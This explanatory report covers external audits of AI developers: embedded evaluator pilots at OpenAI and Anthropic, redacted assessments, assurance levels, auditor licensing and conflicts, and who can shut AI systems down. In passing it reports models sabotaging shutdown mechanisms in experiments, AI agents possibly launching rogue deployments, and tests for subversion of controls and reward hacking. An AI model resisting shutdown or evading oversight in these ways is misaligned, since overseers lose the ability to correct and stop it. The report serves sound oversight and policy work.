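Six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicts that the team will use most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and leave some things unreviewed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but Krell notes that those examiners come in larger, rotating teams with decades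 of practice. Unlike METR, they also answer to a regulator.

Even under these terms, readers could not check the reasoning behind an assessment that METR published in November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Readers got METR's conclusion and learned that evidence was missing, which is more than the public got from the OpenAI pilot.

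### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which have quite different jobs. It said the agreements also supported its commitments under a White House accord.

Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether the company's models try to subvert the controls on them. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. Testing a finished model could hardly settle three of these claims.

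In its first assessment, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI had agreed only preliminarily to the second assessment, which would cover its monitoring systems.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score). Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that in 2027 Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses the results of such tests when deciding whether a model is ready for release.

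Goodfire's role differs from the others'. Its researchers study what happens inside a model (interpretability), and they will help OpenAI monitor training and fix problems. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire would lack technical independence if anyone later asked it to certify them.

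The table compares the main terms of evaluation. Apollo and Transluce have described theirs in the most detail, Transluce in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The last column applies the three-part test of technical, managerial and financial independence.

| Term | What the agreements provide | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December | Managerial: limited, because the end date is fixed before anyone knows what the evaluators will find |
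| Who approves the evaluators' staff | OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | Managerial: weak |
| Who decides on access | OpenAI. Apollo gets agreed models, periods and questions; METR chooses its own priorities within one training run | Managerial: weak for Apollo and Transluce, better for METR. Technical: fairly good, since evaluators can run their own tests |
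| Payment | Transluce takes none, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks. METR takes no money from AI companies | Financial: good for salaries, weaker for computing |
| Redaction | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, including evidence. Apollo's terms rule out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable | Managerial: weak |
| Employee interviews | Apollo can suggest names, but OpenAI selects whom it may talk to | Technical: limited, because OpenAI influences how Apollo comes to understand the problem |
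| Disputes | Transluce can go to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee | Managerial: weak, because nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation decides |

Transluce and METR do well on money and technical skill, but their weakness is nearly all managerial. This is almost the reverse of the concern raised by the experience of Gujarat's factories. Even evaluators that take no fee can lose access, and both Transluce and Apollo hope to get more access next year.

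### What the small print does

Some of these restrictions matter more than others. For instance, OpenAI has a good reason to vet people who will read its source code, and if it rejects a candidate for a bad reason, the evaluator can say so publicly unless the contract forbids it.

The restriction on internal models looks more damaging. Transluce will get access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Unreleased models can be dangerous, which is one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company, yet the public will learn nothing about them from this pilot. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, so the findings should at least reach someone senior, though that doesn't guarantee anyone will act on them.

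Apollo's rule about conversations could also discourage OpenAI employees from speaking openly. Its researchers cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team ran a safety test five times and reported the best result. Apollo can publish this if it finds the five runs in the logs, but if it can't see the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. But asking could reveal who talked, and an engineer who realises this may not mention the runs at all.

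How much a reader should infer from a refusal depends on how often the developer would refuse with nothing to hide. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is hiding a serious problem. If a developer with a problem would refuse a certain request 60% of the time, and one without would refuse it 20% of the time, a refusal triples the odds and raises the chance to 25%. But if the contract allows refusal on such broad grounds that a developer with nothing to hide would refuse 50% of the time, a refusal raises the chance only to about 12%.

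A contract's definition of confidential information affects how much readers can learn from a redaction, as well as how much is hidden. Anthropic's narrow, predefined categories should make a redaction more informative than OpenAI's general right, as Transluce describes it, to remove "intellectual property and other non-public information". But narrow categories don't guarantee much, as METR's November report shows.

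### Does this meet the pledge?

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. So OpenAI and its critics mostly disagree about whether the shortfall is reasonable.

In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

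This objection is important because an evaluator with narrow access has to know that a log might matter before asking for it. An employee can also learn of problems by overhearing colleagues. In the test-editing example, an outsider reading the team's messages might find a joke about the model cheating and ask about it, whereas an outsider with a list of approved documents would have to think of the problem independently. Apollo evidently sees this too. TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo thinks a truly independent evaluation needs the access of an employee, including all relevant data, logs and documents, even if the developer is trying to hide unfavourable information.

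Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that in an independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what the assessors examine, or set different terms for each of them. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI says METR's assessment will be less expansive than METR had proposed in October. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.) Mowshowitz likes the choice of evaluators and is glad the assessments are happening at all. But he notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise, and reads this as a retreat unless the pilots lead to something better.

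In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told NPR (in a report carried by WXPR) that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

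Developers and evaluators both need secrecy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position* that outside evaluation works only with mutual privacy, since developers need to protect their systems and evaluators need to protect their held-out tests. Starting small is also sensible when nobody has much experience, and Apollo had itself recommended in July that developers and evaluators begin with limited data and build up trust.

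But neither secrecy nor inexperience explains why OpenAI's terms are so much narrower than Anthropic's. Anthropic has similar secrets and had no more of a standard to follow, yet a month earlier it gave METR's team roughly the same access as its own risk assessors and let staff talk to the team freely. One difference is that OpenAI admitted four organisations at once, and each extra organisation is another possible leak. That might justify giving Goodfire or Transluce less access, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI gave none of the four the access that Altman had promised. Early 2027 will be a fair test of the promise to deepen access, because Transluce expects to return then for a more complete assessment with broader access.

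### AEF-1 and the missing standard

As OpenAI says, nobody has settled how embedded evaluation should work, but there is a standard for outside evaluation more generally. AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, and sets minimum operating conditions for their work. These cover independence from the developer, sufficient access for the evaluation, and transparency about how the evaluators worked.

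Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot in its final report. It has also promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. A reader could then give "we found no deception" more weight if the evaluators saw 40 of the 42 test sets they requested than if they saw only 4. This is a clear improvement on the OpenAI pilot that summer, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted.

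A minimum standard falls far short of employee-level access. METR and Anthropic have proposed more demanding terms for embedded work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that, the day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and computing systems comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic's four conditions are expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Apollo's terms fall short of METR's proposal most obviously on interviews, since OpenAI picks which staff are interviewed.

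AEF-1 is voluntary, and an evaluator that insists on it alone may lose the work to a less demanding one, as a strict auditor in Gujarat would have done under the old system. Evaluators are in a stronger position if they insist together. Developers can credibly invite only a handful of organisations to examine an advanced model, and a developer that had publicly promised outside evaluation would be embarrassed if all of them refused on the same published grounds.

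## Who audits the company, and who checks the auditors?

A gap in a company's safeguards can last for months without any test of its models revealing it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's 186-page risk assessment of its models. An evaluator who tested a model with its classifiers working would have found nothing wrong, but an auditor who compared the company's stated safeguards with its logs might have found the gap.

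Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company by one of its parts, such as a single model. To avoid such errors, they want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor checks the company's claims, then compares its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Much of the evidence is paperwork, such as incident reports, release checklists and records of who objected to a decision.

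An audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing things like safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring the behaviour of running systems automatically. A certificate would name the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change. In a June progress report, METR (2026) also described periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising, for risks from misalignment, than assessing one model at its release. (Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.)

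### What the auditor takes on trust

No auditor can check everything, so the assumptions auditors make matter. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make those assumptions clear.

At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks testing one system and reading a limited set of documents. The auditor can notice a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or a glaring gap between the company's policies and its documents. But the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so deliberate concealment would probably succeed. For example, if the company says that its 500 test tasks were absent from the training data, the auditor has to accept this.

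At AAL-2, auditors spend months at the company, repeat a sample of its evaluations, interview staff and check that the audited model is the one customers are using. This should expose a company that ran a test five times and reported only the best result. The auditors still assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run or a second system without safeguards.

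An AAL-3 auditor stays with the company for years, can examine any system or decision, and reads internal messages about safety. The audit still depends on trust that the monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Someone who believed the company would exploit any chance to cheat would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that sceptic. Several teams with no shared dependencies inspect the company's buildings without warning, test some of its chips for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty. The auditors must still trust well-studied cryptography and hope that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat.

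| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | Feasible when, as judged in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

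The costs are very uncertain, and the last two dates assume large investments start soon. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor must account for all of a company's computing power, which nobody yet does well. Tools for proving what a chip has computed, or for testing a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, are immature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such tool, but only on small systems not in real use. The top levels also require things that more money can't quickly provide, including several accredited auditors per company and an oversight body that reads their unredacted reports.

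So the audits that are feasible now are much better at catching carelessness than fraud. A chief executive who had secretly trained a model to be loyal to them would be deceiving the auditors, and AAL-1 and AAL-2 auditors assume that nobody is deceiving them.

### METR agrees with Anthropic, but not with its argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. It argues mainly that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across the board without anyone knowing, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if the models misbehaved.

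Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

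These two judgements are compatible. If a method would have reported "low" whether the risk was low or high, its result is almost no evidence, but a reader may have other reasons to think the risk is low. METR's main reason could soon stop holding, though, because Anthropic's models keep getting more capable. The models covered by the review were already three months old when METR published it.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that METR's embedded team would later get. Even so, their view changed, because the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

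Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept its conclusions. METR had also criticized Anthropic in the spring, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. METR (2026) then updated its review in anticipation of revisions to Anthropic's report, and promised another update if the final wording affected its opinion. This is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't suppress unwelcome reviews, but a veto is most worrying when the findings are much worse than these.

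### An assessment with much of its evidence removed

METR's assessment of research acceleration, published on 5 November, was much more thorough. For 11 weeks, its staff studied internal data on Anthropic's training methods, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and some of the team disagreed with each other.

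Some of the supporting evidence is public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average. The gap between 12 and 2 shows why auditors shouldn't rely on interviews alone, though it doesn't prove the employees wrong, since faster individual work may not speed up a whole company equally.

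Anthropic redacted much of the rest. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the shortages or limits that might slow progress. METR had found none that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not very sure of this because its view of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as it received more detailed information.

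Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that helping competitors go faster would increase the risks METR worries about.

The second reason is a good one for not publishing the evidence, but not for withholding it from a second auditor or a government inspector, who could check METR's reasoning without telling Anthropic's competitors anything.

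The assessment may still have had an effect. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic had already been preparing its own analysis, so METR's review may not have prompted the statement.

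### What can a reader infer from a redacted audit?

A reader of the November assessment can reasonably believe that the conclusion is METR's own. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment's opening, mentions a table in which METR lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so the reader knows roughly what is missing.

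Outsiders cannot tell whether another competent team would have reached the same conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

It is also hard to guess whether the redactions make the danger look larger or smaller. A new technique that lets a company train better models sooner is strong evidence of acceleration, and it is also what competitors would most like to know about. A company that redacts only its trade secrets may therefore remove some of the best evidence of danger, even if it isn't trying to look safer. But the missing pages on bottlenecks could have made the acceleration look either more or less likely to continue.

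Redacting evidence is less worrying than refusing access to it, because the auditor has still seen the evidence. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditing standards sometimes allow. They would also let an outside arbitrator settle disputes over whether a reason is good enough.

Hidden evidence is normal in financial auditing. Shareholders who read an auditor's opinion don't see the invoices, but they know that accounting rules define what counts as a serious error and that an inspector can examine the auditor's files. AI auditors have no comparable rules and usually no inspector. The public can sometimes ask the auditor whether the redactions were fair. METR (2025), for example, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI and found the report's redactions justified on balance, but this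 again relies on METR's judgement.

### How four companies approved one report

Redaction gets more complicated when several companies take part. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to detect or shut down.

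METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. None of the four companies could veto the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication. This improved on some earlier arrangements, in which METR had to submit its evaluation reports for approval.

Any company could leave METR's project without the public finding out, at any time before it approved the use of its information. Suppose ten companies join such a project and four have a serious problem. If three of the four leave quietly, the report will cover seven companies, only one of which has the problem. Readers will see a rate of 14% when the true rate is 40%, even if every sentence in the report is accurate. There's no sign that any company left METR's project, but readers would not know if one had.

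METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced some of these decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Each decision is understandable, because an evaluator that embarrasses companies over minor matters may lose the chance to report serious ones. But the same decisions would also benefit a company that performed much worse than the other three.

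### Licensed private verifiers

A law could make auditors less dependent on goodwill. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a system of private regulators, and they have since updated the proposal. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, promotes a similar plan for independent verification organisations.

Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* summarises the plans. The government sets outcome-based safety standards and licenses private verifiers to check whether developers meet them. Developers may choose whether to take part. Those that do must get a certificate from a licensed verifier, and in return they receive partial protection from some kinds of lawsuit. If a verifier's clients fail to achieve the required outcomes, the government can revoke the verifier's licence. Hadfield and Clark would also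 let verifiers penalise developers, a power that Fathom's plan leaves out.

This would spare governments from having to know how to test an AI model themselves. They would decide how much risk is acceptable, and verifiers would compete to find better and cheaper ways to measure it. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that this would also keep the technical facts separate from the political choices. Scholl doubts it, and points out that political fights over vaccines continue even though the evidence shows that vaccines are safe.

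Scholl mainly objects that developers would choose the verifier that does the legal minimum quickly and cheaply, much as banks before 2008 took their business to lenient credit rating agencies, which the government had also certified. Customers may not correct the problem either. A building's buyer wants strict fire codes because they might be inside when it burns, but a company that buys AI may prefer a lightly checked product if other people would suffer most of the harm.

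The protection from lawsuits makes this more serious. If a lenient certificate costs little and reduces a developer's liability, the developer may have less reason to be careful than before the scheme began.

### Assigned auditors and inspectors

The most direct reply to Scholl is to have a public body assign a verifier to each developer, as the researchers did in Gujarat, instead of letting developers choose. Scholl accepts that proposals to reform the rating agencies included random assignment, but argues that it would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

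The public body could still preserve some competition among verifiers by giving more work to those whose findings hold up when another team checks them. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the public body rather than the developers. Like Gujarat's back-checks, this re-checking would suit narrow findings better than overall judgements of risk.

The threat of losing its licence deters a verifier from being lenient only if it is likely enough to be caught. Suppose a licence is worth $50 million to a verifier, and lenient checks bring in an extra $5 million a year. If leniency has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster that makes the verifier lose its licence, the average loss is $1 million a year, so leniency is profitable. If inspectors also examine the verifier's files every year, with a 20% chance of catching the leniency and ending the licence, the average loss rises to more than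 $10 million a year, and leniency is no longer profitable.

The government must also be willing to revoke the licence. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left, and that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, were fined just $745,000. Even fewer organisations can audit a leading AI developer, so larger fines or bans on individual auditors might be more believable threats than revoking a licence.

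Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit "auditor of auditors" carry out this oversight, modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3 and above, an oversight body would read the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. Such a body could have looked at the evidence missing from METR's November assessment and told the public whether it supported the conclusion.

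An inspector should check an auditor's security as well as its judgement, because developers will share less with auditors they consider easy to hack. According to METR, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### Finding auditors who aren't conflicted

Many people who know how to audit a leading AI developer have the kind of personal ties that critics see at METR, and many also own shares in such a developer. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Applying that standard to AI auditors could rule out a good part of a small field whose members often know each other.

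Cooling-off periods, during which someone who leaves a company may not audit it, are a standard safeguard. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to wait before taking a job at a developer, because an auditor who hopes to be hired there has a reason to be lenient. But long waits have a drawback in AI. Engineers who left recently know which logs to ask for, but after three years the systems they remember may no longer exist. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work on a narrow technical part of an audit without leading it.

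This creates a loophole, since the official leader could put their name to a former employee's work. Brundage and colleagues reply that this can happen under any rules on conflicts of interest. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

Auditors who own shares in AI companies pose a similar problem. Barring all of them from auditing might leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, and require everyone else to disclose theirs. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. A stock market listing, such as the one Anthropic has been preparing, should eventually make selling easier, but it won't settle what to do about an auditor whose pension fund owns a little of every large technology company.

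Auditing firms also need enough clients to be able to lose one. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees can threaten its independence. A firm that audited only five AI developers, for equal fees, would get 20% from each. It could lower that share by auditing smaller AI companies or selling consulting, but consulting for Enron gave Arthur Andersen another reason to keep its client happy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without relying on the audited company, but Anthropic will initially fund Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic.

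The pool of auditors could grow faster if organisations combined their skills. Large accounting firms know how to trace records and resist pressure from clients, and specialist groups know how to test models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the two work together, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result. The public inspector would need people with the same mix of skills and would have to compete with auditors and developers to hire them.

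## Who can shut an AI system down?

No outside auditor or evaluator is publicly known to have the power to stop a training run or deployment at a leading AI developer. METR could publish its November assessment of Anthropic, but it could not have delayed the company's next training run.

Stopping an AI system takes both the technical means and the authority to use it, and different people often hold them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an article on how the law halts dangerous machines, describes a hypothetical AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while a child is home alone. The child can see the danger but has no account on the system, and the oven has no off button. It is also common for someone to have the authority to stop a system but not the means. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models built from improperly collected data, but it relies on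 each company's sworn statement that it has done so, because outsiders can't easily check.

### Where can someone apply a stop?

In an AI agent, the model only produces text, such as a request to send an email, and a separate program carries out the request. The model may run on one company's servers and the program on another's. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies usually control these places.

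Suppose a bank's AI agent starts paying refunds to the wrong customers. If the developer stops the model from answering, refunds the agent has already requested may still go out. If the bank cuts off the agent's access to payments, the refunds stop, but the same model keeps working for other banks and may be making the same mistake there. If a cloud provider shuts down the server, someone can restart the program on another. None of these actions recovers money that has already left the bank.

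| Who | What they can stop | What may carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The model, by withdrawing it or refusing requests | Actions already under way, and copies that others have downloaded |
| Cloud provider | The servers it runs | The same program on another provider's servers |
| Deploying company | Its own use, by revoking the agent's passwords and tools | The same model at every other customer |
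| User | Their own session, or a machine with a manual switch | Everyone else's use |
| Court | Whatever its order covers, once someone brings a case | Harm during the case, and anything outside the order |
| Government | A product, a service or a whole class of machines, if it has the legal power | Systems outside its borders |

If a developer has published a model's weights (its learned parameters), nobody can recall all the copies. The target of an attack can sometimes stop the agent carrying it out, too. For example, in July Hugging Face blocked OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were.

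### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that a working procedure for stopping an AI system must specify what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts.

Questions about shutdown are easy to answer for an escalator. It has a stop button that anyone may press, and people can see the danger and recognise it without training. Even so, when a man got caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later.

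The answers are more complicated for a chemical plant, where a sudden halt can cause an explosion. Trained operators shut it down in a fixed order when instrument readings cross limits that engineers set in advance. Someone other than those operators may notice a problem first. After a refinery fire in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge the authority to order one.

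For AI agents, all four answers are incomplete or disputed. The developer, the cloud provider and the deploying company can each stop part of the system. The company that profits from the system usually decides whether the evidence is bad enough to justify a shutdown, and people outside it have little way to get their observations considered.

An agent may also interfere with its own shutdown. Perez cites experiments from 2025 by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. These situations were artificial and designed to provoke resistance. In a benchmark of more realistic ones, the rate was about 16%. Neither figure measures how often agents resist in ordinary use, but both are a good reason to put the shutdown mechanism outside the model,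 for example by revoking the passwords that the agent's program needs. This works whatever the model writes, because the program is conventional software.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez studied this question using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, apply the rules to the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance, which included deciding some of the hardest cases personally.

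In 1,213 incidents AI was central to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80%.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

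So the device that people usually imagine as a "kill switch" was the rarest kind of stop.

The 80% figure is not the chance that a harmful AI system will keep running, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm rarely gets reported. The definition of a stop also excludes action taken after the harm is over. When a security robot knocked into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but the withdrawal does not count as a stop under this definition.

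Perez also found that in 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, no means of stopping the system existed, although one was possible in principle. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these, and technology in 126.

That last split is the weakest part of the study. The coding rules told the models to cite a lack of legal authority whenever the harm came from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes. Claude referred to this rule in its reasoning for 331 of the 506 cases. Without those, 175 legal gaps remain against 126 technical ones, a much smaller majority. The coding was uncertain in general. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on feasibility in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and found that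 five needed correcting.

For systems that act with little supervision, the result reverses: the technology to stop them was missing in 30 cases and the authority in only 5. This result matters more for advanced AI, but 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents. The study is therefore good evidence that institutions do most of the stopping, but it offers rather weak evidence about what it would take to stop the agents developers are building now.

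### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government has already caused a leading developer to withdraw its best models. According to Perez, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5.

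Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

The government pointed to a demonstrated method for getting around the safeguards, but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

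Officials loosened the restrictions on Mythos in late June. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated method, and after the government checked the classifier, Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

It is hard to judge whether the stop was justified. The government has not published the order or its legal basis, so the public account relies heavily on Anthropic's description. If the method gave foreign attackers serious help, a delay of under three weeks was a small burden by comparison. If other models offered the same help, the order provided almost no protection and inconvenienced many people.

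The case shows how poorly the means of shutting down a system can fit the authority to order it. An export control restricts who may receive a technology, but the complaint was about a safeguard that failed for any user. Anthropic could not carry out the order as written, so a restriction on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown. A government may not need formal authority to intervene. Later that month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, although its agreements with the government were voluntary.

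### What the law says about halting

Perez examined forty laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements whose main purpose is to govern AI. Only seven contain a binding power or duty to stop something, and a few of these are narrow. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the same model keeps running for everyone else.

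Three of the seven provide for halting a system in operation. The best known is the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some hiring systems, to let a human overseer interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. The article does not specify who presses the button or when. Under Article 26, a company using such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think normal use may be dangerous. That company often knows less about the system than the provider whose instructions it follows.

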